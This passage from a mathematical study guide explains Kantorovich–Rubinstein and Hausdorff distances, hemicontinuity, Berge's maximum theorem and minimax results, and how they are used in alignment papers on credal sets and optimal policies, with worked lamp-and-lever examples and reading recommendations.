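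$$2^{-n}\sum_{j\ge1}\bigl(2^{-j}-4^{-j}\bigr)=2^{-n}\bigl(1-\tfrac13\bigr)=\tfrac23\cdot2^{-n}.$$

A single test function also attains this value, namely the distance from x to the nearest sequence that is dark from step n on. Its expectation is 0 under $\mu_n$, and under μ it equals the series from the coupling.

The total variation distance between the same two measures is 1 for every n, because the event "the lamp eventually stays dark" has probability 1 under $\mu_n$ and 0 under μ. Their expected discounted rewards differ by $2^{-(n+1)}$, about 0.00049 for n = 10, which is slightly below the Kantorovich–Rubinstein bound.

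A natural plan isn't always the best one. For example, one plan for comparing a fair coin with a coin that lights the lamp with probability 0.6 is to drive both with the same random number at each step, so that they disagree with probability 0.1 each time. This plan has a transport cost of $0.1/(1-0.45)\approx0.18$, but the prefix sum is only about 0.12. The prefix sum is always the exact distance on this space, because one can match as much mass as possible within long prefixes, then within shorter ones, and let the starting length grow. The true distance is therefore about 0.12, and the plan's cost is about one and a half times that.

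### Why the proofs use functions

The triangle inequality follows immediately from the first definition, because for each f the difference between μ and λ is the sum of the differences between μ and ν and between ν and λ. With plans, the proof requires joining a plan from μ to ν with a plan from ν to λ, which uses the gluing lemma. The lecture notes *Analysis on spaces of measures* (2026) leave this as an exercise. The usual proof of the lemma relies on disintegration, so a newcomer who starts from plans needs conditional measures even to verify that the distance is a metric.

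The functions also match what the papers study, since the value of a policy is an expectation. The inframeasure posts also compare measures with different total masses, between which no transport plan exists.

Villani points out that plans are better for upper bounds, because any plan gives one. For example, Gelb's first proposition about credal sets concerns two policies that act in the same environment and agree for T steps. Gelb bounds the distance between the resulting measures by $\gamma^T$, sorting histories into finitely many classes according to their first T steps and comparing the highest and lowest values of a test function on each class. The same bound follows faster from a plan that samples the first T steps once, uses them for both histories, and then lets each policy continue separately. The two histories agree for T steps, so they are never more than $\gamma^T$ apart. A reader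 who finds a chain of suprema hard to follow can often replace it with a plan like this one.

### Gelb's Lemma 3 and Theorem 6.9

Theorem 6.9 in Villani's book connects the distance to weak convergence. For order 1, it applies to measures on a Polish space with a finite expected distance from a fixed point $x_0$. For these, $W_1(\mu_n,\mu)\to0$ exactly when $\mu_n\to\mu$ weakly and

$$\int d(x_0,x)\,d\mu_n(x)\to\int d(x_0,x)\,d\mu(x).$$

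On a compact space the second condition is automatic, because $d(x_0,\cdot)$ is a bounded continuous function.

Lemma 3 in Gelb's proof section on credal sets shows in three steps that, for compact X, if $d_{KR}(\mu_n,\mu)\to0$, then the expectation of every continuous f from X to [0, 1] under $\mu_n$ converges to its expectation under $\mu$. The lemma does not cover the converse.

1. If f has Lipschitz constant 1, the two expectations differ by at most $d_{KR}(\mu_n,\mu)$, by definition.
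2. If f has Lipschitz constant K, then f/K has constant 1, so the expectations of f differ by at most $K\,d_{KR}(\mu_n,\mu)$.
3. If f is only continuous, choose a Lipschitz function g that stays within ε/3 of f. Replacing f by g changes each expectation by at most ε/3. By step 2, the expectations of g differ by less than ε/3 once n is large.

Problem 6 of the self-test used steps 2 and 3 to bound the difference for $\sqrt x$.

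Step 2 has a small gap, because Gelb's test functions take values in [−1, 1] and f/K can leave that range when K < 1. In that case, f already has constant 1, so step 1 applies.

Step 3 depends on compactness. On the real line, the bounded continuous function $\sin(x^2)$ oscillates faster and faster. Any function within 1/2 of it must rise by at least 1 over arbitrarily short intervals, so no Lipschitz function comes that close. The lemma's conclusion still holds on the line, and the portmanteau theorem gives a short proof. The functions $\max(0,1-d(x,F)/\varepsilon)$ from the theorem's proof have Lipschitz constant $1/\varepsilon$, so step 2 covers them, and they are enough to establish the condition on closed sets. Someone who has read Billingsley's first two sections can therefore prove this direction for every metric space without step 3.

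Villani's proof is longer. It first shows that a sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close together in $W_1$ is tight, a lemma that Villani suggests skipping at first reading. Prokhorov's theorem then gives a limit, and a semicontinuity argument shows that this limit is μ.

Lemma 3 does not prove the converse, that weak convergence implies convergence in distance. The converse also does not follow from the compactness of ΔX and the theorem that a continuous one-to-one map from a compact space onto a metric space has a continuous inverse. That theorem needs the map's domain to be compact. The identity map in Lemma 3 goes from the metric topology to the weak topology, but ΔX has so far been proved compact only in the weak topology.

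The right argument uses the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem. Suppose that $\mu_n\to\mu$ weakly but the distance stays above some ε > 0 along a subsequence. For each of these n there is a function $f_n$ with Lipschitz constant 1 whose expectations under $\mu_n$ and μ differ by more than ε. Adding a constant to $f_n$ doesn't change this difference, so we can assume that all the $f_n$ are 0 at one fixed point. They are then bounded by the diameter of X, and by Arzelà–Ascoli some subsequence converges uniformly to a function f. Along this subsequence, the expectations of f under $\mu_n$ and μ get arbitrarily close by weak convergence, so those of $f_n$ do too by uniform convergence, which is a contradiction. Peyré proves both directions for compact spaces in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) and uses this theorem for the second.

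The argument for the history space doesn't need Arzelà–Ascoli. In the prefix sum, the terms for lengths above $k$ add up to at most $2^{-k}$, and only finitely many prefixes have length $k$ or less. So if every prefix probability converges, the distance to the limit converges to zero.

In the general case, Villani takes an optimal plan between $\mu_n$ and $\mu$ for each n and extracts a limit plan with Prokhorov's theorem. A stability theorem from chapter 5 shows that this limit is an optimal plan from $\mu$ to itself, so it moves nothing. The condition on expected distances then rules out a small amount of mass moving very far. On a compact space, no mass can move farther than the diameter, so this last step is unnecessary.

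Gelb defines credal sets as compact, so Lemma 3 is enough to find a worst measure in each one. A reader who instead gets compactness from the weak topology, as in the previous section, also needs the second direction to measure distances.

### How much of Villani to read

The 2009 book has 973 pages, according to the American Mathematical Society's *Book Review* page, and chapter 6 takes up 20 of them (pages 93–112). A newcomer needs the definitions at the start of that chapter, the remark that states the duality formula, Theorem 6.9, and the corollary on bounded distances that follows it. From chapter 5, a newcomer needs only the statement of Kantorovich duality (Theorem 5.10) and the special case in which the cost is a distance. The chapter 5 results matter because Villani states Theorem 6.9 for transport plans, while the alignment papers define the distance by functions.

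The rest of the book can wait, probably for good, because none of the audited proofs uses it. Chapters 7 to 13 cover moving measures along paths and when the best plan is a smooth map. Parts II and III, which begin on page 353 and make up more than half of the book, concern curved spaces. Villani advises non-experts to skip long proofs at first reading. For this purpose, those include the proof of duality, which allows cost functions far more general than a distance.

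The 2006 draft of Villani's *Optimal transport, old and new* contains all of chapter 6 but numbers the results differently. Theorem 6.9 in the published book is Theorem 6.7 in the draft, and Theorem 5.10 is Theorem 5.9. A reader who looks up Gelb's citation in the draft will find a remark about semicontinuity instead.

Villani's earlier book, *Topics in Optimal Transportation* (2003), has the duality theorem in chapter 1 and the convergence theorem in chapter 7 (Theorem 7.12). In his lecture course slides, *Optimal Transport in Geometry* (2008), Villani calls the earlier book an introduction and the later one a reference text. The shortest alternative is Figalli and Glaudo's *An Invitation to Optimal Transport, Wasserstein Distances, and Gradient Flows*, a graduate text with an appendix of solved exercises.

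| Text | Length | Generality | Exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villani, 2009 | 973 pages, of which about 25 matter here | Polish spaces, every order | None in the draft of chapter 6 |
| Villani, 2003 | About 370 pages | Polish spaces for the basic theory, then mostly Euclidean space | Throughout, with a final chapter of problems |
| Bogachev, chapter 8 | About 90 pages | Signed measures and general topological spaces | Many, at the end of the chapter |
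| Figalli and Glaudo | 146 pages | Nearly half of the main chapter on squared distance in Euclidean space | 21 pages, with solutions |

For the compact setting, Gelb's lemma and the Arzelà–Ascoli argument are enough to start on the papers. Villani's chapter 6 is then a good reference, but it is hard to learn the subject from because its proofs deal almost entirely with difficulties that compact spaces don't have. Figalli and Glaudo are better for practice with plans. Bogachev's section 8.3, on metric spaces, is the best place to look up measures with unequal masses. Bogachev's 286-page *Weak Convergence of Measures* (2018) also devotes a chapter to the metrics.

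### Mistakes to expect

On an unbounded space, weak convergence doesn't imply convergence in this distance. Suppose a counter shows n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise, and let the distance between two readings be their difference. These measures converge weakly to the point mass at 0, yet their distance from it is n · 1/n = 1 for every n. The distance can also be infinite. If the counter shows $2^k$ with probability $2^{-k}$ for k = 1, 2, 3, …, the distance from the point mass at 0 is the expected reading, which is infinite. Villani's corollary removes the problem by replacing d with a bounded distance such as d/(1 + d), which changes the distance in the first example from 1 to 1/(n + 1). The problem doesn't arise for histories under the first-difference metric, even if they contain counter readings, because no two histories are more than 1 apart.

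People also confuse $d_{KR}$ with total variation distance. On a space of diameter D, $d_{KR}$ is at most D times the total variation distance, since a plan can leave the shared mass in place and move the rest by at most D. The coin example shows that there is no bound in the other direction. For an event that depends only on the first n steps, the two probabilities differ by at most $2^{n-1} d_{KR}$, because $2^{n-1}$ is the Lipschitz constant of the function that is 1 on the event and 0 elsewhere. For $\mu_{10}$ and μ, this bound is 2/3 for 11-step events, where the largest actual difference is 1/2. For 12-step events the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information. Textbooks also scale total variation differently. Villani's version runs from 0 to 2, so the two coin measures are at distance 2 on that scale.

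The Hellinger distance, which Appel and Kosoy use, behaves like total variation here and is also 1 for the coin measures. It suits their problem because it reflects how easily data can distinguish two hypotheses, and a single infinite history is enough to tell with certainty whether $\mu_{10}$ or $\mu$ produced it. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance does not measure how easily data can distinguish hypotheses, but it is continuous in the weak topology on a compact space, so maxima over credal sets exist. In the earlier lamp example, the Hellinger distance from the point mass at 0 had no maximum over the credal set. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance from that point mass is the expected brightness, $(n-1)/n^2$ for $\mu_n$, and its maximum is 1/4, at $n = 2$.

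The distance depends on the γ in the metric. The coupling of the coin measures gives an expected distance of $\gamma^n/(2-\gamma)$, which for n = 10 is 0.00065 if γ = 1/2 but 0.32 if γ = 0.9. If an agent discounts rewards by 0.9 per step while the metric uses 1/2, the reward isn't Lipschitz, and the distance no longer bounds the change in expected reward. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, that change is 0.17 for these two measures. Using the discount factor as γ avoids this problem, but comparing forecasts that share a long past still requires the rescaling in Kosoy's forecasting paper. For γ = 1/2, multiplying the distance $\tfrac23\cdot2^{-n}$ by $2^n$ gives 2/3 for every n, which is a fairer measure of the disagreement between "always dark" and "a fair coin" from step n on.

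Finally, authors restrict the test functions in different ways. Gelb's have values in [−1, 1]. The bounded Lipschitz distance, which Villani lists among the alternatives, requires the largest absolute value and the Lipschitz constant to add up to at most 1. The results for two point masses are:

| Functions allowed | Points at distance 1 | Points at distance 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant 1 | 1 | 10 |
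| The same, with values in [−1, 1] | 1 | 2 |
| The same, with values in [0, 1] | 1 | 1 |
| Bounded Lipschitz | 2/3 | 5/3 |

On the history space, whose diameter is 1, the first three conventions agree for all probability measures, because adding a constant can move any function with Lipschitz constant 1 into the required range without changing the difference between its integrals. For measures with different masses, adding a constant does change that difference. If one measure puts mass 1 on a point and another puts mass 3 on it, the constant function c gives a difference of 2c, so the distance is infinite without a restriction on the range. If the functions are restricted to values in [−1, 1], as in the inframeasure posts, the distance is 2.

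For signed measures, no choice of range makes the distance match the weak topology. For example, the signed measures with mass n at 0 and mass −n at $1/n^2$ approach zero in the distance, because the integral of a function with Lipschitz constant 1 is at most 1/n. But the integral of $\sqrt x$ is −1 for every n, so they don't approach zero in the weak topology. Diffractor and Kosoy give this mismatch as one reason for dropping signed measures in *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory*.

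## Working with sets of measures

An agent with a credal set ranks policies by their worst cases, and the credal set changes with the policy. Proving that some policy is best therefore requires tracking how whole sets of measures change. Economists have a similar problem, because the set of things a consumer can afford changes with prices. Aliprantis and Border's book, written with economists in mind, covers most of the theorems that the agent papers need here.

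### How far apart two credal sets are

Let X be a compact metric space and let d be the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance on ΔX. As before, D(Ψ→Φ) is the largest distance from a measure in Ψ to its nearest measure in Φ, now measured by d. The *Hausdorff distance* between two credal sets is the larger of the two one-sided distances:

$$ d_H(\Psi,\Phi)=\max\bigl\{D(\Psi\to\Phi),\,D(\Phi\to\Psi)\bigr\}.$$

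It is at most ε exactly when every measure in either set lies within ε of some measure in the other.

If "lit" and "dark" are at distance 1, then for a single pull of a lever, two measures that give the lamp chances p and q of lighting are |p − q| apart. Suppose Ψ allows chances from 0.4 to 0.9 and Φ allows chances from 0.5 to 0.7. Then D(Φ→Ψ) = 0 because Φ lies inside Ψ. But the chance 0.9 in Ψ is 0.2 away from the nearest chance in Φ, so D(Ψ→Φ) = 0.2, and the Hausdorff distance is 0.2.

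Appel and Kosoy use both kinds of distance, with Hellinger distance in place of d. They compare a forecast with a hypothesis by the one-sided distance, since a vague hypothesis can be true even when the forecast is much more precise. They use the Hausdorff distance to replace an infinite class of hypotheses with a finite list, chosen so that every hypothesis in the class is within ε of one on the list. They enlarge each listed hypothesis to include all measures within ε of it. If a hypothesis M is true and N is a listed hypothesis within ε of M, the enlarged N contains M, so it is also true. The learner therefore only has to consider the finite list of enlarged hypotheses.

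For credal sets, the Hausdorff distance also measures how much worst cases can differ:

$$d_H(\Psi,\Phi)=\max_f\bigl|\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f]-\mathbb{E}_\Phi[f]\bigr|,$$

where f ranges over functions with Lipschitz constant 1. It's easy to see that the right-hand side is no larger than the left. Take the worst measure in Φ for f. Some measure in Ψ is within $d_H$ of it, so the worst case over Ψ is at most $d_H$ higher than the worst case over Φ, and the same holds with the sets swapped. The other direction needs a minimax theorem, and it needs the sets to be convex. For example, the two-element set "certainly lit or certainly dark" has the same worst cases as the set of all chances, but the Hausdorff distance between them is 1/2.

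### Separating a measure from a credal set

The separation theorem for credal sets is as follows. If Ψ is a credal set on a compact metric space and ν is a measure outside it, there is a continuous function f with

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[f]<\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb{E}_\mu[f].$$

Kosoy's forecasting paper uses this function as a bet. The payoff $f-\mathbb{E}_\nu[f]$ has expected value zero if the forecast ν is right, and positive expected value under every measure in Ψ. For example, suppose the lamp has a 0.3 chance of lighting under the forecast and at least a 0.4 chance under the model. A bet that costs 0.3 and pays 1 if the lamp lights then earns at least 0.1 on average if the model is true.

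Kreyszig's chapter on the Hahn–Banach theorem doesn't quite lead to this result. The usual version for normed spaces separates sets that are closed in total variation, and the separating linear function need not be integration against a continuous function. For example, the set of measures on [0, 1] that give the point 0 probability zero is convex and closed in total variation, and the function that maps μ to μ({0}) separates it from the point mass at 0. Integration against a continuous f can't separate them, because the point masses at 1/n belong to the set and converge weakly to the point mass at 0. This convergence also shows that the set isn't weakly closed, so it isn't a credal set.

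The right version is separation in locally convex spaces, covered in chapter 5 of Aliprantis and Border. The reader also needs to know that every weak*-continuous linear function φ on the signed measures is integration against some continuous f. By continuity, φ is bounded on a neighbourhood of zero that restricts only finitely many integrals $\int f_1\,dm,\dots,\int f_k\,dm$, so φ is zero whenever all of these integrals are zero. By linear algebra, φ is then a linear combination of the k integrals, and the same combination of $f_1,\dots,f_k$ is the required f.

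### Credal sets that depend on the policy

Let Λ be a correspondence that assigns a credal set to each policy, and let policies $\pi_n$ converge to π.

- Λ is *upper hemicontinuous* at π if $D(\Lambda(\pi_n)\to\Lambda(\pi))\to0$ for every such sequence. Every measure allowed by a late $\pi_n$ is then close to one allowed by π.
- Λ is *lower hemicontinuous* at π if $D(\Lambda(\pi)\to\Lambda(\pi_n))\to0$ for every such sequence. Every measure allowed by π is then a limit of measures allowed by the $\pi_n$.

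An upper hemicontinuous correspondence can suddenly get larger at the limit, and a lower hemicontinuous one can suddenly get smaller. If Λ is both upper and lower hemicontinuous, it is continuous in Hausdorff distance.

Textbooks define hemicontinuity with open sets, so their definitions don't need a metric. The definitions above agree with theirs when the sets are compact and the spaces are metric. Delatte (2022), in *Lecture 10. Berge’s maximum theorem*, warns that definitions differ between authors. Aliprantis and Border omit conditions that some others include, so it's worth checking the definition before using a theorem from another book.

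### Gelb's proof that an optimal policy exists

Gelb assumes finitely many actions and observations and losses between 0 and 1, so the worst-case loss is a maximum and the best policy minimises it. A set of environments determines Λ, and the loss g(π) may vary continuously with the policy.

**Proposition 1 (the credal set varies continuously in $\pi$).** The previous section showed that if $\pi_n$ and $\pi$ agree for $T$ steps, the measures they induce in any one environment are at most $\gamma^T$ apart. Pairing the two measures for each environment therefore bounds the Hausdorff distance between $\Lambda(\pi_n)$ and $\Lambda(\pi)$ by $\gamma^T$. Gelb deduces Hausdorff convergence from convergence in each environment separately. That would not be enough by itself, but the proof works because the bound is the same for all environments.

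If the measures from the environments don't form a credal set, one has to add their mixtures and limits. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (Caprio, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding them never increases the Hausdorff distance between two compact sets. The proof uses a different metric for weak convergence, but it relies only on the property that when two pairs of measures are mixed with the same weights, the distance between the mixtures is at most the weighted average of the two distances. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance also has this property, so the result holds for it too.

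Proposition 1 would be false if the Hausdorff distance were defined using total variation, as it is when Gelb's main post introduces it. Suppose the lamp always stays dark, and let $\pi_n$ pull L for n steps and R from then on. These policies converge to the policy that always pulls L, but each produces a different history from that policy, so the total variation distance between their distributions over histories is 1 for every n.

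**The loss function can be held fixed (Lemma 5).** Replacing $g(\pi_n)$ with $g(\pi)$ changes every expected loss, and therefore every worst-case expected loss, by at most $\max|g(\pi_n)-g(\pi)|$, which tends to zero.

**Proposition 2 (the worst-case loss is continuous).** Let m be a worst measure for π. By lower hemicontinuity, there are measures $m_n$ in $\Lambda(\pi_n)$ that converge to m. The worst-case loss of $\pi_n$ is at least the expected loss under $m_n$, so in the limit it can't fall below the worst-case loss of π. For the other direction, we take a subsequence along which the worst-case losses tend to their highest limit, and choose a worst measure for each $\pi_n$ in it. By compactness and upper hemicontinuity, these measures have a subsequence that converges to a measure in Λ(π), so the highest limit is at most the worst-case loss of π.

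**By Corollary 1, the optimal policies form a nonempty closed set.** With a prior over several such correspondences, the quantity to minimise is an average of continuous functions bounded by 1. The average is continuous by dominated convergence, and the space of policies is compact, so some policy attains the minimum. The optimal policies form a closed set because they are the points where a continuous function equals its minimum.

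### The same result from Berge's theorem

Berge's maximum theorem concerns a maximum over a set that moves. Let Θ and Y be topological spaces, let f be a continuous real function on Θ × Y, and let Γ be a correspondence from Θ to Y with nonempty compact values. If Γ is both upper and lower hemicontinuous, then

$$v(\theta)=\max_{y\in\Gamma(\theta)}f(\theta,y)$$

is continuous in θ, and the set of maximisers is nonempty, compact and upper hemicontinuous. Delatte gives a complete proof in two pages and identifies the theorem as 17.31 in Aliprantis and Border.

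To apply Berge's theorem, let Θ be the space of policies, Y be ΔX, Γ be Λ, and f(π, μ) be the expected value of g(π) under μ. The function f is jointly continuous by the estimate in Lemma 5 and the definition of weak convergence, and Λ satisfies the theorem's condition by Proposition 1. The theorem then gives Proposition 2, and Corollary 1 follows as before.

Citing Berge's theorem therefore replaces more than a page of Gelb's argument with a few lines, but Proposition 1 still has to come first. Gelb's proof of Proposition 2 is in effect a proof of Berge's theorem using sequences. Wilkins (2016), in *MA3486 Fixed Point Theorems and Economic Equilibria*, gives a similar proof for subsets of Euclidean space, which suits readers who find the proof with open sets hard to picture.

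A third proof of Corollary 1 is shorter than the other two. For a fixed environment, expected loss is a continuous function of the policy. If the worst-case loss of π exceeds some number c, then some environment gives π an expected loss above c, and the same environment gives nearby policies an expected loss above c too. So the worst-case loss may drop at a limit but can't jump up there, a property called lower semicontinuity. By Fatou's lemma, the average of worst-case losses over a prior is also lower semicontinuous. A lower semicontinuous function on a compact space attains its minimum, and its minimisers form a closed set. The corollary therefore doesn't need the Hausdorff distance, or even compact credal sets.

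| Proof | What one has to check | What it gives besides an optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gelb's | Finitely many actions and observations; a set of environments determines Λ | Continuity of the worst-case loss |
| Berge's theorem | Λ is upper and lower hemicontinuous with compact values | Continuity, and control over how the worst measures vary |
| Supremum over environments | Expected loss is continuous in the policy for each environment | Nothing |

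The third proof is enough for a reader who only wants to know that an optimal policy exists. Berge's theorem is the one to use when Λ doesn't come from a fixed set of environments.

### A game with no best choice

Suppose an agent picks a number p in [0, 1], nature picks q, and the reward is (1 − p)q. If p > 0, nature must pick q = 1. If p = 0, nature may pick anything in [0, 1].

For p > 0, the agent is guaranteed a reward of 1 − p, so p = 0.01 guarantees 0.99. But at p = 0, nature can pick q = 0, and the agent gets nothing. The guaranteed reward can therefore get arbitrarily close to 1, but no choice of p guarantees exactly 1.

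Every hypothesis of Berge's theorem holds except lower hemicontinuity at p = 0. The reward is continuous, the agent chooses from a compact set, and nature's options form a nonempty compact convex set for every p. This set is upper hemicontinuous in p, since {1} lies inside [0, 1]. Lower hemicontinuity fails because nature can pick q = 0 when p = 0, but has no option near 0 for any positive p.

If the rule is reversed, so that nature must pick 1 when p = 0 and is free otherwise, upper hemicontinuity fails. The worst-case reward is 1 at p = 0 and 0 everywhere else, so it is discontinuous, but p = 0 is still the best choice. Lower hemicontinuity alone is enough for a best choice to exist, provided the reward is continuous and the agent chooses from a compact set. Trinity College Dublin's *Historical Note on Berge's Maximum Theorem* (2018) traces the theorem to separate results in Berge's book,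 one of which covers the lower hemicontinuous case.

An ordinary environment can't produce the original game if p is the probability that the agent pulls R, because the environment responds only to the lever the agent pulls. A predictor who knows the agent's policy could produce the game by treating "never pulls R" differently from "almost never pulls R". Anyone who models such predictors has to check lower hemicontinuity separately.

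Making the predictor slightly less sharp restores a best choice. Suppose nature may pick any q from min(1, p/δ) to 1, for some δ below 1/2. Nature's options now vary continuously with p. The agent is guaranteed a reward of (1 − p)p/δ for p up to δ and 1 − p beyond that, so its best choice is p = δ, which guarantees 1 − δ.

### Michael's selection theorem

Some proofs require choosing one point from each set of a correspondence so that the choices vary continuously. Michael's theorem guarantees that this is possible for a lower hemicontinuous correspondence from a metric space to a Banach space (a complete normed space) if its values are nonempty, closed and convex.

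The proof builds successively better approximations. Given ε, we pick any point $y_x$ from each Γ(x). By lower hemicontinuity, Γ(x′) comes within ε of $y_x$ for all x′ near x. We then average these local choices, using continuous weights that add up to 1. Because Γ(x′) is convex, the average at x′ also lies within ε of Γ(x′). We repeat this with ε/2, ε/4 and so on, keeping each new function close to the previous one. The functions converge uniformly, and the limit's value at each x lies in Γ(x) because the sets are closed.

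Signed measures with the weak topology don't form a Banach space, but we can embed ΔX in one. Let $u_1,u_2,\dots$ be a dense sequence of continuous functions with values in [−1, 1]. The map that sends μ to the sequence $2^{-j}\int u_j\,d\mu$ embeds ΔX in the space of square-summable sequences and preserves mixtures and weak convergence. The theorem therefore applies to credal sets.

Michael's theorem cannot in general be applied to the set of maximisers in Berge's theorem, because Berge's theorem only makes that set upper hemicontinuous and Michael's needs a lower hemicontinuous correspondence. For example, suppose nature picks x in [−1, 1] to minimise xy, where y is the agent's choice. Nature picks −1 when y > 0 and 1 when y < 0, and every x in [−1, 1] is a minimiser when y = 0. The minimum, −|y|, is continuous, but any rule for nature's choice is discontinuous at y = 0.

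The jump can't occur if the minimiser is unique. Appel and Kosoy prove directly that if f(x, y) is continuous and strictly convex in x, and x ranges over a compact convex set, then the minimising x depends continuously on y. This also follows immediately from Berge's theorem, since an upper hemicontinuous correspondence whose values are single points is a continuous function. Appel and Kosoy use the lemma to show that the squared Hellinger distance from a forecast to a credal set is differentiable, and hence that the bettors in their prediction market keep the same total wealth whatever happens.

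The one use of Michael's theorem in the audited papers, in the inframeasure posts, was unnecessary. It is safe to put off learning it.

### Sion's minimax theorem

Suppose nature secretly connects the lamp to one of the two levers. An agent who has to announce a lever first can't guarantee that the lamp lights, because nature will connect the other lever. An agent who sees the connection first can always light the lamp. If both sides may randomise, the order no longer matters, because the agent can guarantee at least a 1/2 chance of lighting the lamp and nature can guarantee that the chance is no higher.

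Sion's theorem is a general result of this kind. Let K be a compact convex set and C a convex set, each in a topological vector space. Let f(x, y) be concave and upper semicontinuous in x, and convex and lower semicontinuous in y. Then

$$\max_{x\in K}\inf_{y\in C}f(x,y)=\inf_{y\in C}\max_{x\in K}f(x,y).$$

The full theorem allows somewhat more general functions. Only one of the two sets has to be compact, but the theorem fails if neither is. Suppose the agent and nature each pick a whole number, possibly at random, and the agent gets 1 if its number is larger and 0 otherwise. Whichever of them has to announce a distribution first loses with probability close to 1, because the other can then pick a large enough number.

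Sion's theorem completes the proof of the formula for the Hausdorff distance. By definition, $D(\Psi\to\Phi)=\max_{\mu\in\Psi}\min_{\nu\in\Phi}\max_f\,(\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]-\mathbb{E}_\nu[f])$. Because Φ is compact and convex, the theorem lets us swap the minimum over ν and the maximum over f. D(Ψ→Φ) is then the maximum over f of the highest expectation of f over Ψ minus the highest over Φ. Replacing f with −f turns the highest expectations into worst cases.

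Appel and Kosoy cite no source for the theorem. They use it to rewrite the quantity that controls their regret bounds. For a given distribution over actions, consider mixtures of hypotheses with total weight at most 1. Each mixture has an expected regret r and an expected squared Hellinger distance c from the current belief. Appel and Kosoy want the largest r among mixtures with $c\le\varepsilon^2$. They show that one can drop the constraint and charge a price γ for distance instead:

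$$\max_{c\le\varepsilon^2}r=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\max\bigl(r-\gamma(c-\varepsilon^2)\bigr).$$

The mixtures form a compact convex set, but the prices range from 0 to infinity, so a minimax theorem that requires both sets to be compact would not apply directly.

A reader can avoid Sion's theorem here by drawing a picture and using separation in the plane, which is much easier. The points (c, r) fill a convex region. Among those with c at most $\varepsilon^2$, the highest has some height v. The region contains no point with c at most $\varepsilon^2$ and r greater than v, so a straight line separates it from all such points. The line can't be vertical, because the empty mixture has c = 0 < $\varepsilon^2$. Its slope is the value of γ at which the two sides are equal.

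None of the five books has a section on minimax theorems. Chapter 17 of Aliprantis and Border comes closest, since Berge's theorem and the Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan theorem together imply the case where both sets are compact and f is continuous. The full statement first appeared in Maurice Sion's *On General Minimax Theorems* (1958), but Hidetoshi Komiya's *Elementary Proof for Sion's Minimax Theorem* (1988) is three pages long and better to read first.

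### The same tools in a paper on credal sets

Caprio and colleagues study what happens when a rule repeatedly turns one credal set into another. Their paper is good practice for someone who has just learned these theorems, because it uses most of them within a few pages.

The first result is that if X is a compact metric space, then so is □X, the space of credal sets on X, with the Hausdorff distance. The nonempty closed subsets of a compact metric space are known to form a compact space, so it is enough to show that a limit of credal sets is convex. Any two measures in the limit set are limits of measures in the approximating sets. Mixtures of the approximating measures stay in those sets, which are convex, and converge to the same mixture of the two limits, so the limit set contains that mixture too.

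They then describe each credal set by listing the highest expectation its measures give each function in a dense sequence of continuous functions. By the separation theorem, different credal sets have different lists. These lists form a compact convex set in a space of sequences, so a fixed-point theorem from chapter 17 of Aliprantis and Border applies. Any Hausdorff-continuous map from □X to itself therefore leaves at least one credal set unchanged.

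Caprio and colleagues determine which lists of highest expectations come from a credal set. For a single pull, let u be 1 if the lamp lights and 0 otherwise. Highest expectations of 0.9 for u and −0.4 for −u describe the chances from 0.4 to 0.9. Highest expectations of 0.3 for u and −0.4 for −u are impossible, since the chance would have to be at most 0.3 and at least 0.4. Their general condition rules out such contradictions, and also numbers that are higher than the rest of the list allows.

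The existence of a fixed point doesn't mean that repeated updates reach it. Suppose an observation is possible under two hypotheses but always twice as likely under the first. Each time an agent makes the observation, Bayes' rule doubles the odds of the first hypothesis. An agent who starts with a 1% credence in it approaches certainty. An agent who starts with the set of all credences from 0 to 1/2 approaches the set of all credences from 0 to 1, because the upper end approaches 1 while a credence of 0 never changes. This update rule is continuous, but it has several fixed points.

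Convergence does follow if the rule multiplies every Hausdorff distance by at most q, for some q < 1. Suppose a lit lamp stays lit with a chance between 0.6 and 0.8, and a dark lamp lights with a chance between 0.2 and 0.4. If the chance that the lamp is lit now lies between a and b, the chance at the next step lies between 0.2 + 0.4a and 0.4 + 0.4b. Complete ignorance is the interval [0, 1], which becomes [0.2, 0.8], then [0.28, 0.72], and approaches [1/3, 2/3]. Each step multiplies the distance to this limit by at most 0.4, so every starting interval converges to it. Caprio and colleagues prove a result of this kind for processes in continuous time on any compact metric space.

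### How to use Aliprantis and Border

The relevant parts of the third edition come to just over 50 pages out of more than 700:

| Topic | Chapter | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Hausdorff distance | 3 | 109–118 |
| Separation of convex sets, and dual pairs | 5 | 197–212 |
| Credal sets described by their highest expectations (support functionals) | 7 | 288–293 |
| Hemicontinuity | 17 | 555–568 |
| Berge's maximum theorem | 17 | 569–570 |
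| Michael's selection theorem | 17 | 587–590 |
| Sion's minimax theorem | No section | – |

Chapter numbers in Aliprantis and Border differ between editions, so readers should check which edition a paper cites. "Correspondences" is chapter 16 in the second edition (1999) and chapter 17 in the third, which added a separate chapter 7.

The book grew out of Aliprantis and Border's seminar for economics students at Caltech, who needed results scattered across many specialist monographs. This makes it very good for looking things up. A reader who meets an unfamiliar step about a correspondence can usually find the theorem there, with its exact hypotheses, and follow the references back to earlier chapters.

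It is less suitable as a first text. It states most results for general topological spaces, where sequences aren't enough and proofs have to use nets, which generalise sequences. A newcomer would spend much of the time learning to handle cases that never come up in the compact setting. A better order is to read Gelb's proof of Proposition 2, then Delatte's two pages, and then chapter 17 up to Berge's theorem. *Continuity of correspondences* (Border, 2010) covers the same definitions more briefly, for anyone who wants more practice with them before opening the larger book.

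## Building and conditioning measures on histories

So far, we have assumed that a policy and an environment determine a measure on infinite histories. Step-by-step sampling, the rule in Kosoy's thesis, fixes the probability of every event that depends on finitely many steps. We need a theorem to extend these probabilities to an event like "the reward exceeds 1/2 infinitely often", which depends on infinitely many steps.

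### From one prefix length to the next

For the first section's policy (start with L and switch levers after a dark lamp) and simple environment (the lamp lights with probability 3/4 after L and 1/4 after R), multiplying step by step gives the following, with probability 0 for every prefix not listed:

| Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 |
|---|---|---|
| L1: 3/4 | L1 L1: 9/16 | L1 L1 L1: 27/64; L1 L1 L0: 9/64 |
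| | L1 L0: 3/16 | L1 L0 R1: 3/64; L1 L0 R0: 9/64 |
| L0: 1/4 | L0 R1: 1/16 | L0 R1 R1: 1/64; L0 R1 R0: 3/64 |
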